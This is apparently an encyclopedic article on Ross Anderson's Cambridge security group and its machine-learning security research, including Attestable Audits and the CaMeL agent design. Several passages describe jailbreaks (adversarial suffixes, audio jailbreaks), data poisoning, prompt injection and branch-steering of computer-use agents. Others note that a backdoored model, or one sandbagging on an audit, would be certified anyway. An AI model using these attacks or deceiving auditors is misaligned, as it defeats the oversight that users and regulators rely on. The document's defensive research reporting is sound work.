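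Anderson and thirteen other specialists, including the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, examined the wider question of client-side scanning in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). Client-side scanning uses software on a person's own device to check its contents, so encrypting messages in transit no longer keeps them private. Schneier (2021), a co-author, wrote in *Security Risks of Client-Side Scanning* that they had begun well before Apple's announcement and were more concerned with the general idea than with Apple's version.

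Police and intelligence agencies had argued that encryption kept them from evidence, and scanning on people's devices seemed to offer access without breaking it. But the University of Edinburgh's *Ross Anderson looks into impact of client-side scanning on citizen’s privacy* points out that software on every device searches the law-abiding along with suspects, and that people can edit pictures to cause both false alarms and misses. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Bugs in our pockets?* (2021), European officials had already discussed scanning videos and text, and extending the scans to terrorism once they had won the argument on child protection.

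Widespread protest led Apple to delay the launch, and in December 2022 the company dropped the plan. Anderson later criticised British and European bills that he thought would require similar scanning. His technical results support only part of his case, showing that a determined offender can evade a scanner and that a malicious person can frame somebody. They don't settle whether governments would extend the list, which is a political prediction, or how much privacy to give up to catch less careful offenders, which is a question of values.

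### Are the attackers realistic?

Researchers who invent attacks often assume more access or patience than a real criminal has. Anderson partly agreed, as his remark about stealing traffic cones shows. The real attacks in his textbook are mostly crude, and they include three that didn't require anyone to compute a gradient. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its users, and shut it down after 16 hours because trolls had taught it racist language. Job applicants put the word "Oxford" in their CVs in white text to get a better rating from screening software. In 2020 an artist pulled a handcart with 99 phones around Berlin, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam wherever he went.

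Such cases support the critics' view that attackers prefer easy methods, but they also show that people will attack machine learning systems when they have something to gain. When there is enough money to be made, attackers can also be patient. Anderson and Shumailov mention that professional malware writers test their malware against the standard defences and adjust it until it gets through.

The criticism has little force against *Bad Characters*, because anyone can paste hidden characters into a commercial translator. It applies much more to the data-ordering attack, which requires control of a company's training system.

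The group also relied heavily on small models, in work from the Taboo Trap to the model-collapse experiment. University researchers can rarely afford to train much larger ones. Experiments on a small model can show that a mechanism exists, and much larger models have since proved vulnerable to backdoors and to attacks that waste computation.

A small experiment is a poor guide to how large an effect will be elsewhere, and early figures can mislead even for the same kind of model. Both the 2020 textbook and the paper on manners state that a confusing image can slow a vision system by about 20%, far more than the final measurements in *Sponge Examples* support. The group's work is therefore best used as a list of things to test when judging a current product.

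### What Anderson said about AI risk

Anderson worried more about the people and companies that control AI than about AI that escapes control. He contributed an essay to *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), a collection of answers by nearly 200 scientists and writers. He wrote that "the coming shock isn't from machines that think" but from machines that extend human perception. He imagined a forest where the animals see in black and white until a predator with colour vision arrives. Half of their camouflage stops working, and they don't know which half. In the same way, software can infer people's sexuality or politics from traces they didn't know they had left.

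He asked who would have this new sight. If a police officer can see a passer-by's arrest record, can the passer-by see complaints of brutality against the officer? He expected governments and advertisers to shape what people perceive through such tools, since somebody has to pay for them. MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, gives the title of the book version as "He Who Pays the AI Calls the Tune" in its selection of the essays, *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*.

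Anderson's 2020 textbook mentions a future "in which the robots take over" only in passing, alongside predictions that people will upload their minds and become immortal. He attributes these predictions to evangelists and others caught up in the excitement, and contrasts them with older AI researchers who taught that it was all pattern matching. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to creating beings that are immortal and intelligent but not conscious, and Anderson replies that companies already fit that description. His own criticisms were that machine learning strengthened the largest technology firms and made surveillance and authoritarian government easier.

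He also warned about products that don't work. He agreed with Arvind Narayanan that machine learning had made real progress in perception, some in tasks that need judgement, such as spotting hate speech, and none in predicting people's lives, such as who will commit a crime. He said that evidence could disprove this claim and looked forward to checking it in a 2030 edition. These opinions date from before large language models came into wide use, so they are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

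In 2023, after such models had spread, Anderson compared them to fire, as a useful tool that pollutes the environment, in *Machine learning* on Light Blue Touchpaper. Here too, the danger comes from how people use the technology. It would be wrong to count him among people who expect AI to destroy humanity, but these remarks are too brief to be a considered rejection of that view.

Other security researchers also found the question awkward. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier explained that he had signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, even though he didn't believe AI would cause human extinction. He had read the statement as grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear war, risks that deserve serious attention but not panic.

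### AI security and AI safety

AI security deals with people who attack or misuse AI systems. AI safety also covers harm that no attacker intends, including harm from a model that has learned to pursue goals its developers didn't want. Anderson's definition of security engineering covers malice, error and mischance, so it can include both. Model collapse is a harm without an attacker, but it involves deteriorating data rather than a model with its own goals.

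Security engineers have experience with trusted parties who turn out to be dangerous. The designers of hardware security modules assume that some of a bank's own staff may be dishonest, and limit what any one of them can do. Martin and Mercer (2025) apply this thinking to AI, treating a system with legitimate access to an organisation as a possible insider threat that could harm people in pursuit of its own mission. They warn that human insiders are still not easy to manage after decades of experience, and that the risks from AI insiders are new and poorly understood.

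A practical advantage of this approach is that engineers can restrict a model's access, provide fallbacks and record where the model came from without knowing whether its goals are good. These precautions are far from universal. The University of Cambridge described AI agents as having constant access and "essentially no security architecture" in a March 2026 announcement of public talks by the doctoral student Hanna Foerster.

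The group's own defences transfer less well to a model that has acquired an unwanted goal in training. Such a model could pursue the goal in response to ordinary inputs, with activations that the Taboo Trap accepts as normal. Sanitising the input wouldn't help, since the fault is in the model. A signature or a log of the training data wouldn't reveal a goal that developers had instilled by mistake.

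A threat model also starts from what the attacker wants. Security engineers can usually guess this, because thieves want money and spies want information. When an AI model may have learned the wrong goal, the hardest part is finding out what that goal is, and the group's papers offer no method for doing so. Limiting the model's access reduces the damage it could do but also makes it less useful, and a company that profits from the model while others bear the risk has little reason to set strict limits.

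## How did the group change after Ross Anderson's death?

Anderson's death left the security group without a senior member who worked on attacks on machine learning. The research continued at Cambridge, mainly under Robert Mullins, the computer architect who had worked with Anderson's team since 2018. Many of the collaborators had already moved to other universities.

### Retirement and death

The University of Cambridge's archive of recorded *Security Seminar* talks lists Shumailov at Cambridge in October 2020, when he presented *Sponge Examples*, and at Oxford in November 2022. Zhao finished his Cambridge doctorate in 2021 and later joined Imperial College London, but he is still a visiting researcher in the Cambridge department.

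Cambridge made Anderson retire in September 2023, when he turned 67. He called this unlawful age discrimination and campaigned against it. According to Stajano, Anderson had prepared for his retirement by taking the Edinburgh chair in 2021, because Edinburgh had no compulsory retirement age, and he began to supervise students there as well. Anderson wrote on his home page, *Ross Anderson*, that after September 2023 he was "20% at Edinburgh and (officially) 20% at Cambridge".

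When Anderson retired, his workload seems to have fallen less than his contracted hours. In 2023–24 he was teaching three courses at Cambridge and one at Edinburgh, organising the group's seminars, helping to run the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre and advising seven research students. Machine learning was still a large part of the group's research. Within eleven days in late 2023, Dahiya spoke at the seminar about random number generators, Khachaturov about adversarial examples that people can make by hand, and Boucher about compilers.

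Anderson died unexpectedly at home on 28 March 2024, according to the announcement by Beresford (2024), a security researcher who heads the department. The archive of recorded seminars stops nine days before his death, perhaps only because nobody took over the recording.

### The group's members in 2026

In November 2026 the University of Cambridge listed eight academics in the group. Alice Hutchings studies cybercrime, Robert Watson studies operating systems and the kind of processor protection used in CHERI, and Simon Moore and Markus Kuhn study hardware. Larry Paulson works on formal methods, Martin Kleppmann on distributed systems, Stajano on human factors, and Beresford on privacy and mobile computing. None of them lists attacks on machine learning as a research interest, and none co-wrote the group's main papers on the subject.

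A group photograph from June 2022 includes Anderson, Shumailov and Anderson's student Jenny Blessing. None of the three is on the 2026 list, but all the other senior people in the front row are. Shumailov had left long before Anderson died, so only part of this change resulted from Anderson's death.

The pattern is similar among the research students. Ten of the seventeen on the list state a topic, and the closest to the earlier work is hate speech detection. The others include stolen data, zero-knowledge proofs (which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else) and attacks on chips.

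Lists like this can be out of date or incomplete. This one includes Hannah Pankow, whom Light Blue Touchpaper described as an incoming student in 2025, so somebody has updated it since then. But it leaves out Christoph Schnabl and Bill Marino, who listed the department as their address on a 2025 paper about AI audits. They may have left, or they may belong to another group.

The University of Cambridge's *Annual Report 2024-25* announces two new permanent academics in the department, one in human-computer interaction and one in wearable computing. Neither appointment suggests that the department has replaced Anderson with another specialist in AI security. The report also describes the department as the smallest computer science department in the Russell Group, an association of British research universities. With so few posts, it can easily lose its expertise in a subject when one professor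 leaves.

Most of the security work in the annual report is in fields the group studied before it took up machine learning. The CHERI team won two awards and £1.99 million to help companies adopt its technology. Kuhn and his student Eric Peng won a prize for the data and code behind an attack on Kyber, a new encryption standard meant to resist quantum computers. They showed that an eavesdropper could learn secrets from the power a small chip uses while running Kyber.

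The Cybercrime Centre, which Anderson founded with Richard Clayton, also continued. In its first ten years it shared data with almost 500 academics at more than 100 universities. Anderson's two research assistants, Clayton and Hridoy Dutta, are still on the group's list.

### Anderson's last students

The seven research students on Anderson's home page were Blessing, Boucher, Eleanor Clifford, Khachaturov, Marino, Lawrence Piao and Anh Viet Vu. None was on the group's list in November 2026, but some had finished their studies. Boucher had submitted his thesis in December 2023, three months before Anderson died, and had worked for Microsoft while he was a student.

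Khachaturov finished his doctorate under Mullins. His thesis, *Technical and societal implications of machine learning security* (2025), lists both Mullins and Anderson as advisers. It combines attacks, defences and a policy proposal, much as Anderson's research did.

One of the attacks fools an image classifier with simple marks that a person can make by hand. Khachaturov had presented that work at the seminar before Anderson died. Another makes changes to a sound recording that people can't hear but that cause a language model that accepts audio to break its rules. Khachaturov and Mullins supervised a visiting student, Isha Gupta, on a paper about such "audio jailbreaks" in autumn 2024, so at least part of this research came after Anderson's death.

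Khachaturov also reports that larger language models learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data more readily than smaller ones. This is a stronger claim than Souly and colleagues' finding that about the same number of poisoned documents was enough to poison models of every size they tested. Both can be true, because a model's susceptibility may depend on the behaviour the attacker wants and on the stage of training.

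One of Khachaturov's defences, Adversarial Suffix Filtering, removes text that an attacker has added to the end of a request to make a model ignore its rules. It does this before the model processes the request, so the developer doesn't have to change the model. The filter resembles the input cleaning that the group had recommended in *Bad Characters*. Khachaturov also found a weakness in watermarks for generated text, which are statistical patterns in a model's choice of words. In a long conversation, other participants begin to copy the pattern without meaning to, so a detector could mistake their text for the model's.

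The policy proposal concerns AI-generated misinformation on social media. Platforms would require stronger proof of identity from accounts with larger audiences, while ordinary users could keep their pseudonyms. This would make it harder to run a large anonymous account, but would do less to stop someone from spreading the same message through thousands of small ones.

Khachaturov continued to teach the subject. According to the University of Cambridge, he gave a short informal course in early 2026 on how to engineer reliable and secure software with unreliable tools. He also supervised undergraduate projects on a lie detector for language models and on the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. In a profile for his scholarship fund, *Dr David Grigorovich Khachaturov*, he says he is now lead AI security researcher at the company FrontierOne.

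It is less clear who took on the others. Clifford, the first author of *ImpNet*, was still a doctoral student in late 2024 and lists security, privacy and machine learning among several interests on the personal page *Eleanor Clifford*. Piao published the 2025 study of how AI companies handle reports of flaws. Marino worked with members of Beresford's team on the paper about audits.

### Attestable Audits

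*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest example of AI security research by the remaining staff. Its co-authors include Beresford and Daniel Hugenroth, a researcher in his team. It presents a way to test a model's safety when the company that made it and the auditor don't trust each other.

A company doesn't want to give an auditor its model's parameters, because a rival could copy them. The auditor doesn't want to give the company the test questions, because the company could train its model to answer them. Even if they agree on a test, a customer can't tell whether the model answering questions today is the one that passed.

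Schnabl and colleagues solve these problems with a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a sealed area that modern processors can set up inside an ordinary computer. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it. The hardware can also perform remote attestation, which means signing a record of the software it has loaded with a key that nobody can extract.

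The audit works as follows:

1. The enclave starts from published software and creates a pair of encryption keys, one public and one secret. The hardware signs a record of the software and the public key.
2. The company and the auditor check the signature. Each then encrypts its own material with the help of the public key and uploads it. The company sends the model, and the auditor sends the test program and questions.
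3. The enclave runs the test and releases only an overall result. The hardware signs a statement that ties the result to cryptographic fingerprints of the model and the test, and the statement goes into a public log. Unlike Apple's NeuralHash, these fingerprints change completely if anyone alters the file.
4. When a customer later sends a question, a second enclave loads the model and stops if its fingerprint doesn't match the log. Otherwise it returns the answer with a new signed statement.

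The statement in the last step covers

hash(M) ‖ p ‖ x ‖ R

where hash(M) is the model's fingerprint, p the question, x the answer and R the audit result. The symbol ‖ means that the enclave joins the items together before the hardware signs them. If the answer is harmful, the customer can show a regulator which model gave it and what score that model had received.

The threat model covers attackers who intercept or alter messages and attackers who control the machine, including those who copy its memory or measure its side channels. It excludes attacks that only stop the service. Everyone must also trust the maker of the secure hardware, which was Amazon in the experiment.

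The participants could repeat the audit on hardware from several makers and later choose which signature to believe. This would make a false result harder to pass off, but the model and the questions would be less safe, since a flaw in any one maker's hardware could expose them. The paper cites several successful attacks on enclaves, including one from 2025.

### The test and its cost

Schnabl and colleagues tried the system on Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model published by Meta. The enclaves had limited memory and couldn't use graphics processors (GPUs), so the team compressed the model to 4 bits per parameter. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summaries and toxic conversation. For comparison, they ran the compressed model on an ordinary processor and the uncompressed one on a GPU.

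| Measure | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to the reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The small differences between the first two columns come from randomness in how the model picks its words. The enclave therefore didn't noticeably distort the results, but compression lowered the scores for knowledge and summaries. Over 500 prompts, the enclave and the GPU differed by only one toxic answer.

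By the prices in the paper's table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives a figure of 21.7 times, but that compares the GPU with the ordinary processor. The enclave was also about 110 times slower than the GPU, so a 100-token answer would take almost a minute. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves that include a GPU could reduce the extra cost to about five times, though they didn't test this. Such enclaves couldn't yet combine several GPUs, which the largest models need.

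For models that are too large to audit directly, the paper proposes that an enclave compress the model and sign a statement linking the two versions. The company could then have the small version audited and offer the large one to customers. The signature proves that the small version came from the large one, but not that they behave alike. The difference of 7.5 percentage points on general knowledge is a reason to be careful with this shortcut.

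The system prevents people from falsifying or mixing up results, but an audit can still miss problems that its questions don't reveal. If a model has a backdoor and no question contains the trigger, the enclave will certify it like any other. It will also certify a model that deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do, a problem the paper mentions in its introduction.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use the signed statements in court after an accident. Anderson had concluded from a case in the 1990s that anyone who designs a system to provide evidence should expect a hostile expert to examine it in detail. He had helped defend John Munden, a policeman convicted of attempted fraud after complaining to his bank about withdrawals he hadn't made. The bank maintained that its systems were infallible but wouldn't let the defence examine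 them, and Munden was acquitted in 1996.

*Attestable Audits* partly meets that standard. Anyone can inspect and rebuild the enclave's software, but only the auditor and the regulator know the audit's questions. A victim's lawyer would need a court or the regulator to reveal them before an expert could judge whether the audit had tested the car properly.

### Machine learning security under Mullins

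Mullins says his current research includes "efficient and secure machine learning" (*Robert Mullins*), and he invites doctoral students to work on hardware for AI governance (*PhD Research Opportunities*). His group is now the main one in the department doing the kind of research he began with Anderson, Shumailov and Zhao.

Hanna Foerster's career shows continuity in the group. In 2023–24 she took a master's degree under Anderson, Mullins and Shumailov, who had already left Cambridge. Anderson died before the academic year ended. That autumn she began a doctorate under Mullins, with Zhao as co-supervisor, and Shumailov has co-written most of her papers since then, according to the University of Cambridge.

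Several of her papers return to subjects that Anderson's team had studied. *LightShed* (2025), which she wrote with researchers in Darmstadt and Texas, defeats tools that slightly alter pictures to protect them from AI, as markpainting does. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2025) shows that small differences in a model's responses can reveal what equipment it runs on. As with *Sponge Examples*, the attack depends on knowing how chips run neural networks. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2026), co-written with Gal, who worked on model collapse, applies data poisoning to models that write out their reasoning.

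Foerster has also worked with Papernot, as Shumailov did before her. In June 2026 she, Papernot and other colleagues published *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, about malicious programs that spread from one computer to another. She presented the subject to the British and Japanese governments' AI institutes that summer.

### Former students at other organisations

On 25 March 2025, more than 100 people came to Cambridge for Rossfest, a one-day symposium in Anderson's memory (Dietrich, 2025, *Review of RossFest, Cambridge, UK; March 25, 2025*). The University of Cambridge says that 31 people earned doctorates under Anderson. Six of his former doctoral students organised the symposium and chose short research papers for a memorial book. Three of the six worked at Cambridge, two at American universities, and one, Shumailov, at Google DeepMind, which helped pay for the event. The University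 of Cambridge's *Twenty-ninth International Workshop on Security Protocols*, held over the next two days, invited papers on any security topic he might have wanted to argue about.

At Google DeepMind, Shumailov worked on CaMeL (2025), a design that separates planning a task from reading untrusted text, to limit the damage malicious instructions can do. By October 2025 he was building a company to secure AI, according to his page, *Ilia Shumailov*. He and Zhao founded the AI Sequrity Company, where Foerster worked part-time on similar defences in spring 2026. This work developed out of the earlier collaboration and was not a result of Anderson's death.

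In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster, Shumailov, Mullins, Zhao, Papernot and others extended the design to agents that operate a computer by viewing the screen, clicking and typing. Foerster described the system to the University of Cambridge in March 2026. One model plans every step of a task, such as booking a flight, before it has seen any web page. A second model looks at the screen but can only answer narrow questions, such as where the search box is. A malicious page can make the second model give a wrong answer, but the page can't add a step to the plan.

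Companies had doubted this would work, since websites change and a search may return something unexpected. Foerster said her team had built a working system and tested it successfully on a standard set of real-world tasks. A plan can allow for some surprises, for example by including a later flight in case the first is full. But an agent that can't change its plan will still have trouble when something unforeseen happens.

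Foerster acknowledged that the design also leaves a weakness. An attacker who can't add a step may still influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. For instance, a dishonest website could make a cheap flight look full so that the agent buys a more expensive one that the plan allows. In October 2026 Foerster, Shumailov, Zhao, Mullins and Giulio Zingrillo published *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, which deals with this problem.
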